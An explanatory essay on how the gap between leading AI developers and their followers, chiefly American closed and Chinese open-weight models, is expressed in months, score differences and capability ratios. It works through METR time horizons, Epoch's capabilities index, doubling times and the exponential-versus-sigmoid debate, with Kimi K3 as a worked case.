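# How Far Behind Is "Months Behind"? Logarithmic and Linear Comparisons of AI Developers and Their Followers

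## One gap, several descriptions

At any given time, a handful of artificial intelligence (AI) systems lead, and other companies, countries and whole classes of model trail them. Journalists, governments and researchers express the gap as a lag in months, a difference between test scores, a percentage or a multiple. Most public discussion concerns the United States and China. American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them, while many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

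In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Seven weeks later, on 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, and gave index scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one. Some of the contrast reflects events between the two reports, as Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, and Washington had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. But the reports also measured the gap differently, the first as a percentage and the second in months and index scores.

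The 3 per cent figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, it refers to LiveBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models on questions, puzzles and tasks. V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figure, called this "comparable performance", although only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese.

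Tom's Hardware describes the gap in time. It starts from an estimate of three to six months and says the gap might reach nine if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It names no source for the nine-month figure. Its scores of 65 and 47, the latter for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, come from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which had changed its method in the preceding weeks, slightly to the disadvantage of the Chinese models. The difference is 18 points, or 28 per cent of the higher score. So even the two percentages that a reader could calculate from these articles, 3 and 28, concern different tests and different Chinese models.

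A single article can mix lags in time with gaps in percentage. China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the Chinese lag at two to three months, and Stanford's AI Index, which found the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. That gap is smaller than October's "lowest on record", and it dates from two months before Bloomberg Intelligence's count of 9 per cent. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, announced in a report on open-source AI that the gap between open and proprietary models had narrowed to "just 3%". Tom's Hardware covered the same report under the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which gives the gap in months.

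### Frontier, follower, lag and gap

In the following example, the test and the date stay fixed. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with closed models on the Artificial Analysis index as it then stood. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had done so 3.4 months earlier.

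The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given date, represented in this example by Fable 5. A *follower* is any developer, country or class of models that trails the frontier, here GLM-5.2. The *score gap* is the difference in points between two systems on some measure at one date, here 9. The *lag* is the time between the frontier reaching a level and a follower reaching it, here 3.4 months.

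The same two scores also give two percentages, since 51 is 15 per cent below 60 and 60 is 18 per cent above 51. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Fable 5 was about 17 per cent "cleverer" than GLM-5.2, close to the larger figure, and put the time between GLM-5.2 and a comparable Western model at about four months. The article also cited an analysis of earlier models by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, in which Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

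The phrase "17 per cent cleverer" relies on a *capability ratio*, which is one system's value on a measure divided by another's. This ratio is meaningful only if the measure has a true zero. A 60-kilogram load is 18 per cent heavier than a 51-kilogram load because zero kilograms means no weight. A score of zero on an exam does not mean zero ability, so it is unclear what the ratio of two exam scores measures.

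*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and the *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. People who describe "the gap" in months usually mean the backward-looking lag, because it requires only past data, whereas the forward-looking lag is a forecast. The two can differ widely. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. From the trend in Chinese models, the same analysis projected that they would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April, until March 2027, eleven months after its launch.

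### Linear and logarithmic scales

On a *linear scale*, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 31 to 32. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 16 to 32, because both are doublings. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the number of doublings it takes to reach it from 1, so the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

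A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal stretches of time, and its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a doubling time of one period.

| Period | Value | Increase over the previous period | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
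| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

On a linear chart, the values look almost flat in the early periods and then rise more and more steeply. On a logarithmic chart, the same values form a straight line because their logarithm rises by 1 each period.

If a follower repeats the leader's path exactly one period late, its lag never changes. In period 2 the leader has 4 and the follower 2, a difference of 2. In period 5 the leader has 32 and the follower 16, a difference of 16. The ratio between them stays at 2, and their distance on the logarithmic chart stays at 1. A journalist could truthfully report that the gap has grown eightfold, using differences, or that it has not changed, using ratios or lags.

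All of this depends on the leader doubling each period. If the leader gained one unit per period instead, a follower one period late would stay one unit behind, and the ratio between them would approach 1. The lag is one period in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to distinguish them.

### The measures

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a marking scheme, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. No model can score above 100 per cent, so such a score is a *bounded measure*. The Artificial Analysis index combines many benchmarks into one number between 0 and 100, using weights the company chooses. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the weighting, and therefore reads the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability.

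The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, also combines many benchmarks into a single score, but by statistical estimation. The statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and assigns each AI model the capability value that best predicts its results. The scale has no ceiling. It also has no natural zero, so ratios of ECI scores are not meaningful, but differences are if the statistical model's assumptions hold. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, and by 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so converting points into months at a fixed rate would be unreliable.

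The choice between these two indices can affect the estimated gap more than the arrival of a new model. scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The estimate also depends on subject matter. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI for cybersecurity and found that Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware reported this as a gap "in intelligence", a much broader claim than Barry's.

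METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised the *time horizon*. According to IEEE Spectrum, METR records how long people take to complete a series of tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and notes how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. A horizon of eight hours refers to work that takes a skilled person eight hours, however long the model takes. Because hours have a true zero, ratios between horizons are meaningful. IEEE Spectrum reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months. That figure is now dated, and scaling01 puts the recent doubling time at about four months.

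*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It also has a true zero, but it measures what a developer put into a model and is by itself little guide to how capable the model is. Epoch AI's data list 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, an estimate that Epoch marks as speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a ratio of about 11. Yet their ECI scores are 150.0 and 148.2, a difference well within the margins of error, and they were released less than six months apart. One could therefore describe the gap between these two models as a factor of about 11 in compute, about two ECI points, or less than six months.

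### The dispute

Policy makers have reason to care how the gap is described. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

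Some argue that measuring a lag in months makes a large lead sound small. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, places the Chinese open-weight models on their own exponential curve, typically six to twelve months behind the frontier, and observes that on an exponential "each change over a fixed window is larger than the one before it". He applies this to slow-moving institutions, but it also applies to any follower with a constant lag. If the doubling time is four months, the nine-month lag in Tom's Hardware's article is two and a quarter doublings, so the frontier models would be able to complete tasks nearly five times as long. The lag may also be larger than the public leaderboards suggest. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that in May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight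 months behind and saw the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant.

Critics reply that the growth looks exponential because of the unit of measurement. When Epoch AI compared trends across several measures, its researchers took the logarithm of the time horizon because this puts progress on a roughly linear scale. The ECI needs no such step, and scaling01 describes progress on it in points per year. If that progress is linear, a four-month lag equals the same number of points next year as this year. More data of the same sort cannot settle the matter, since both descriptions can fit the same models. Defenders of the time horizon can say that an hour of skilled work, unlike a point on the ECI, has a price; scaling01 favours the horizon partly because it is "economically interpretable". That is a good reason to use it when estimating how much work an AI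 system could take over, but a much weaker reason to call a system with twice the horizon twice as capable.

Another objection is that the multiple, even if correct, may not matter in use. The Decoder argues that beyond some threshold, "good enough" performance at a low price could attract more customers than the best performance at a premium. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Customers do use such models. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, with about 85 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in thirty days. According to Mozilla's figures, however, open models account for roughly a third of real-world use but only 4 per cent of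 revenue. Low prices must explain part of that disparity, and the rest may come from customers who still pay a great deal for the last few months of progress.

For security, the lag in months may be more useful than the ratio. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Since anyone can download GLM-5.2, that lag is roughly how long defenders have after a capability appears at a few closed providers before it spreads to everyone else.

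## From a lag in months to a ratio of capability

To convert a lag into a ratio, one has to know how fast the frontier is growing. Suppose that capability, on some measure with a true zero, grows exponentially with a doubling time T, and that the frontier starts at a value C₀. After a time t the frontier has reached

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T),

because t/T is the number of doublings that fit into t. A follower with a lag of L has the value that the frontier had a time L ago, which is C₀ × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing the frontier's value by the follower's removes both C₀ and t:

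ratio = 2^(L/T).

The exponent L/T is the number of times the frontier doubled during the lag. If L and T stay constant, so does the ratio, but the absolute difference doubles every T because it is a fixed share of the frontier's value, 1 − 2^(−L/T). If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, a one-hour shortfall in time horizon grows to 64 hours in two years.

The inverse formula turns a ratio into a lag:

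L = T × log₂(ratio).

Naam makes this calculation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he writes that under exponential growth "even a 100-fold difference is only 7 doublings". The number is closer to 6.6, and 6.6 doublings take about 27 months at a doubling time of four months and nearly four years at a doubling time of seven months. The formula gives the backward-looking lag when we use the frontier's doubling time. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier, so it depends on the follower's own doubling time. A follower nine months behind a frontier that doubles every four months has 2.25 doublings to make up. If the follower doubles only every seven months, that will take almost 16 months.

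The next table applies the formula to two recently reported lags: Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models and the nine months that Tom's Hardware gave as a possible Chinese lag.

| Doubling time of the frontier | Ratio at a lag of 4 months | Ratio at a lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 89 days (2.9 months) | 2.6 | 8.4 |

The capability ratio depends as much on the doubling time as on the lag. A follower nine months behind at the slowest pace of doubling has a smaller ratio to make up than one four months behind at the fastest.

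In his remark about fixed windows on an exponential, Mollick says explicitly that a short lag can hide a large difference. More often, writers make the point about growth in general. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* recalls how newspapers played down Covid-19 when it had infected only 300 people outside China, and calculates that a quantity doubling twice a year grows by a factor of a million in a decade. The same arithmetic applies to lags, but a lag of a few months requires the trend to hold only for those months, most of which have already passed. Naam starts instead from a hundredfold difference. He compares benchmark forecasts with real work and argues that counting in doublings makes such an enormous discrepancy sound like something a couple of years will fix.

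### Where the doubling times come from

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the time horizon, gives the seven-month figure for growth since 2019 and notes that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, supports that suspicion. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the speed-up comes from the tasks. On the old suite, with largely the same models, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which steepened the trend between them. At a lag of nine months, shortening the doubling time from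 109 to 89 days raises the ratio from 5.7 to 8.4, even if the AI systems themselves are unchanged.

METR gives no margin of error for the 89-day estimate. For the 131-day estimate, it gives a range of 107 to 161 days, so the ratio at a nine-month lag could be between about 3.3 and 5.9.

Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months, the figure scaling01 uses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and the exponential trend continues for some capabilities. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time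 of 3.6 months and says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week. At that rate, a four-month lag is a capability ratio of 2.2 and a nine-month lag a ratio of 5.7. For current comparisons, four months is therefore a better doubling time to use than seven months or 89 days.

If the doubling time is itself shrinking, no single value of T is accurate, and one has to count the doublings the frontier made during the lag. The doubling time may be shrinking now. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

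All these doubling times are for self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. For tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight, a METR note of January 2026 puts the horizon 40 to 100 times lower. Because C₀ cancels, a lower level does not change the ratio, but a slower growth rate does. Naam argues that growth is slower on real work. By his adjusted reading of OpenAI's internal data, models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

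OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same work with a different measure. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Those seven months can't be used as T in the formula, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent and so could double only once more.

### A check on two models

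METR's January table provides a measured pair to compare with the formula. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, 222 days later. METR estimates their horizons at 121 and 320 minutes, a ratio of 2.6. A company that released a model exactly equal to o3 on the day Opus 4.5 came out would have been just over seven months behind.

For a lag of 222 days, the formula predicts a ratio of 2.2 using the doubling time since 2019, 3.2 using the one since 2023, and 5.7 using the one since 2024. The measured ratio falls between the first two and corresponds to one doubling every 158 days. An average over two years can be a poor guide to the seven months that a particular lag covers. The 89-day doubling time since 2024 predicts too high a ratio here because the steepest growth came earlier. METR put GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, at 5 or 6 minutes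 on the new suite, so the horizon doubled about every 75 days in the eleven months before o3.

The measurements are also imprecise. METR's confidence intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) overlap. METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the models' performance is correlated. Even so, it sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. With a doubling time of four months, 20 per cent is about one month of progress, so time horizons can't detect a lag of a few weeks.

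The ratio also changes with the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the older suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. For o3, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon is therefore 3.1 times o3's at 50 per cent but 1.35 times at 80 per cent. METR says the long-run trends at the two success rates are very similar, so discrepancies like this should even out over many models, but most claims about who is ahead compare only two.

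### Horizons above 16 hours

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person, then finding the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR needs both tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails, and it has been running out of tasks that models usually fail. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report of February 2026. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite of tasks.

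Estimates were already uncertain below 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, which the inverse formula converts to about 15 months of progress at the four-month pace, longer than any of the Chinese lags in dispute. METR has plenty of tasks suited to a follower several months behind, so most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the leader's estimate.

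Noise in the human times is another source of error. METR estimated very tentatively in a March 2026 note that correcting for it could lower the 50 per cent horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. If the follower's horizon stayed the same, a 30 per cent cut to the leader's would shorten the calculated lag by about two months, and a 60 per cent cut would shorten it by more than five.

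### Linear and S-shaped growth

The formula holds only for exponential growth. If capability instead rises by a fixed amount b per month, the difference stays at b × L. Between o3 and Opus 4.5 the horizon rose by 199 minutes in 222 days, or about 27 minutes a month. At that constant rate, a four-month lag would always have meant a gap of about 109 minutes. The follower would have had 211 minutes when the leader had 320, a ratio of 1.5, and more than 38 hours when the leader had 40. But growth has been faster than linear. A straight line would have brought the frontier to only about 11 hours by November 2026, when Faisal reported a horizon of a work week.

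When a measure rises steadily, dividing a gap by the yearly rise gives the lag. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, divides a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's internal capability index by a trend of 29 points a year and gets three weeks. Turning the gap into a ratio requires a rule that ties points to some quantity with a true zero. Naam reports such a rule for the ECI, by which about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. The 8 points that Epoch AI measured between the best open-weight models and the closed frontier would then be a ratio of about 3. Epoch AI's four-month lag for the same models gives a ratio of 2 at the four-month doubling time. The first ratio is about 50 per cent higher than the second, but a rule of thumb and an average lag could hardly be expected to agree more closely.

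Growth can also follow an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*. The usual version is the logistic curve,

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness and t₀ is the inflection point, at which growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. The curve is then at half its ceiling. Well before t₀ it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/r. The table follows a leader and a follower up such a curve with a ceiling of 100, an early doubling time of four months and a constant lag of four months.

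| Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.98 |
| 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 1.90 |
| 58.6 | 41.4 | 17.2 | 1.41 |
| 95.0 | 90.5 | 4.5 | 1.05 |

The difference peaks half a lag after t₀, when the leader is as far past the inflection point as the follower is short of it, and then shrinks. The ratio falls throughout. With a four-month lag, the difference is between four and five points twice, once when the leader is nearly twice as capable as the follower and once when the two are almost level.

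*Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that benchmark scores follow this kind of curve. It replies to Mollick, who drew exponentials through the scores on four tests. On GDPval, where judges compare AI systems' work with that of professionals, his curve would have passed 100 per cent in April 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the latest eight models all fell below the exponential. The objection is sound for scores with a maximum, and it rules out applying 2^(L/T) to them. It is weaker evidence about the underlying ability, because the ceiling comes from the marking scheme. The time horizon has no such ceiling, so a prediction that it will level off needs support from the data.

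### The sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani claimed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 models that had each been state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a sigmoid, but had reported an inflection point far in the future.

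The average squared miss is 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they minimised misses in the horizon itself, while METR minimised misses in its logarithm. On a linear scale, a 10 per cent miss on Codex-Max's 173 minutes counts roughly ten times as much as missing GPT-4's 5 minutes altogether. The sigmoid therefore mainly follows the models of 2025, whose horizons on METR's old suite rose almost in a straight line, from 56 minutes in February to 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. On a logarithmic scale every doubling counts equally, so the six earlier years bring the fit closer to an exponential.

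Ge and colleagues accept that data of this kind cannot rule out either curve, so they support their fit with a proposed mechanism. In their second model, capability is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning that developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. The second climbs steeply as the first flattens, so their product can look like one unbroken exponential. They also prove more generally that, with any number of evenly spaced sigmoids, growth is exponential before the first inflection, slows as each component levels off, and stops after the last. For a follower with a constant lag, the capability ratio would then shrink in stages as the doubling time lengthens.

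When fitted to METR's data, the two-part model puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. The model scores 204 on the same measure of error, better than METR's curve, but Ge and colleagues note that it has more parameters and that they did not test it on data outside the sample. They describe the result as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say that only a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would prevent a plateau.

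METR objects to logistic fits in general because the early part of the curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Later measurements allow a more specific test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and METR's estimates on either side of June 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, so the simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. In December 2025, METR had already published a higher estimate of 289 minutes on the old suite for Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. But that estimate's confidence interval began at 110 minutes, so it could not rule out that ceiling.

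Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. The low end of its interval is 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes. The new suite gives higher values for recent models, but raising the ceiling by 55 per cent, as much as GPT-5's estimate rose, only brings it to about 310 minutes. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 also exceeded the exponential forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts her January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, which was already more than the long-run trend implied. An estimate of half that length appeared within weeks, though she does not take it literally because the suite was nearly saturated.

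The two-part model is hardly more accurate. A seven-month doubling time would have raised the frontier from Codex-Max's 173 minutes to about six and a half hours by July 2026, when the two-part model's forecast was due to diverge from METR's trend. Opus 4.6 had probably passed this level in February. By November, according to Faisal, the frontier was at about a work week and still doubling every 3.6 months.

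The evidence against a plateau is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were asked to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Ge and colleagues could also be right about the mechanism even though the plateau did not arrive on the date they predicted. Adding a third technology to the product would let their model fit the growth since July 2026, but the model could not then give a date for the plateau until someone worked out when the third technology levels off.

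## How the lag is measured

Turning a lag into a ratio requires measuring the lag first, and published lags vary more than the doubling times do. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a single analysis gives lags from just over one month to just over six.

In the basic procedure, an analyst picks a measure on which both the leaders and the follower have scores, lists the leading models by release date, and keeps only those that beat every earlier one. The analyst then finds the first of these models to pass the follower's score and counts the time from that model's release to the follower's release.

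The following closed models and scores come from Epoch AI's data of May 2026.

| Release date | Closed model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

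Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. No closed model in the table has that score, because each release jumps past the levels in between, so scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag. The first uses the next model above K2.6, Gemini 3 Pro, and gives a lag of 5.0 months, which is too short because Gemini 3 Pro was already better than K2.6. The second uses the next model below, GPT-5, and gives 8.4 months, which is too long. The third fits a smooth trend to each side's record and measures the horizontal distance between the two lines.

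scaling01 prefers the fitted trend because it leans neither way and also indicates whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Its drawbacks are that the answer depends on the kind of curve and that a smooth line hides sudden breaks. scaling01 counts one or two such breaks in about five years: the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and, less certainly, that of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

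The distance between the low and high figures depends on how often the leaders release models. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since agents became the main use, compared with 120 days between frontier releases in the preceding period and 213 days before that. At the 213-day pace, the models on either side of a follower could easily be seven months apart.

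The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. If a follower releases a model every three months, and each is five months behind at launch, its lag ranges from five to eight months and averages six and a half. Lags measured on launch day therefore tend to be shorter than averages over a period.

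The measured lag for a past release can change when Epoch AI re-estimates models' scores. In the October 2025 data, Moonshot's original Kimi K2 scored 134.8, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed ten months before K2's release. By May 2026, K2's score was 140.6, and the first closed model to pass that level was o1, released 6.8 months before K2.

### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose the follower trails by D points on a scale where both sides improve steadily, the frontier by f points a year and the follower by g. Then

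backward-looking lag = D / f,  forward-looking lag = D / g.

The two are equal only if f and g are equal. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8. With a gap of 8 points, Moonshot would stand where Anthropic stood 3.8 months ago, but would need 7.0 months to reach Anthropic's present level. By then Anthropic would be another 14.5 points up. (The rate for Anthropic depends heavily on an estimated score for Claude Mythos Preview, and is 18.1 without it.)

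If the leader releases a far stronger model tomorrow, the forward-looking lag lengthens at once, but the backward-looking lag stays the same because the date on which the frontier passed the follower's level doesn't change. Analysts who report only the backward-looking lag therefore leave out any recent lead that no follower has matched.

Followers eventually match old leaders, and the lag can then be calculated from the release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of o1-preview's benchmark levels on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. This lag can be assigned to either September 2024 or January 2025. Using January, the follower's date, makes comparison over time fairer, because a series that uses the leader's date has to leave out every recent level that followers have yet to reach, and those include the longest waits.

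### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios added that American companies and policy makers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead.

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or work with very long texts. In Epoch AI's first results on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

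scaling01 then calculated the lag on two broader measures.

| Measure | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Next model above (Fable 5) | 1.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Next model below (Opus 4.8) | 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Fitted trends | 2.9 |
| ECI | Next model above (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 4.4 |
| ECI | Next model below (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 5.3 |
| ECI | Fitted trends | 6.1 |
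| ECI, forward to Mythos Preview | Trend of Chinese models | 11 |
| ECI, forward to Mythos Preview | Trend of Moonshot's models | 8.6 |

On either measure, the trend lines give a longer lag than the neighbouring models. K3 was better than the Chinese trend predicted, and in July nobody could know whether it was an outlier or the start of a faster trend. Changing the measure makes a bigger difference than changing the method, adding more than three months in every row.

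The figures for the Artificial Analysis index use published scores, but several inputs to the ECI rows are scaling01's estimates. Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 first converted K3's Artificial Analysis score into an ECI score of 158.3, using the relationship between the two indices across other models. When Epoch AI's first benchmark results arrived, scaling01 used them and Moonshot's results to calculate the ECI directly, getting 155.5 with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May scores, the bottom of that interval is just below GPT-5.2 Pro, which would make the lag 7.1 months, and the top is just below GPT-5.5, which would make it 2.8 months. The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months accounts for the spacing of releases but not for the uncertainty in K3's score.

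The forward-looking rows also depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has published the model's score only on its own version of the index, and scaling01 converted that score to an ECI of 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. The fitted trend for Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027. Even if 161 is exactly right, the forward-looking lag could be anywhere from 8.7 to 14.4 months because the trend is uncertain.

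The 11 months also start from Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April, before K3 existed. The wait is less than eight months from K3's release. The lag is more than twelve months if the count starts on 24 February, when Anthropic's employees first had access to a version of Mythos.

Other assessments of K3 gave both shorter and longer lags. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues selected for agents, which would mean no lag, but they preferred Fable for daily work. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind and probably six. That was fewer months than before, but thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now".

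### Epoch AI's average

Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, because a single model on its launch day is weak evidence about open-weight models in general. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It reports the average of these daily lags, which is four months.

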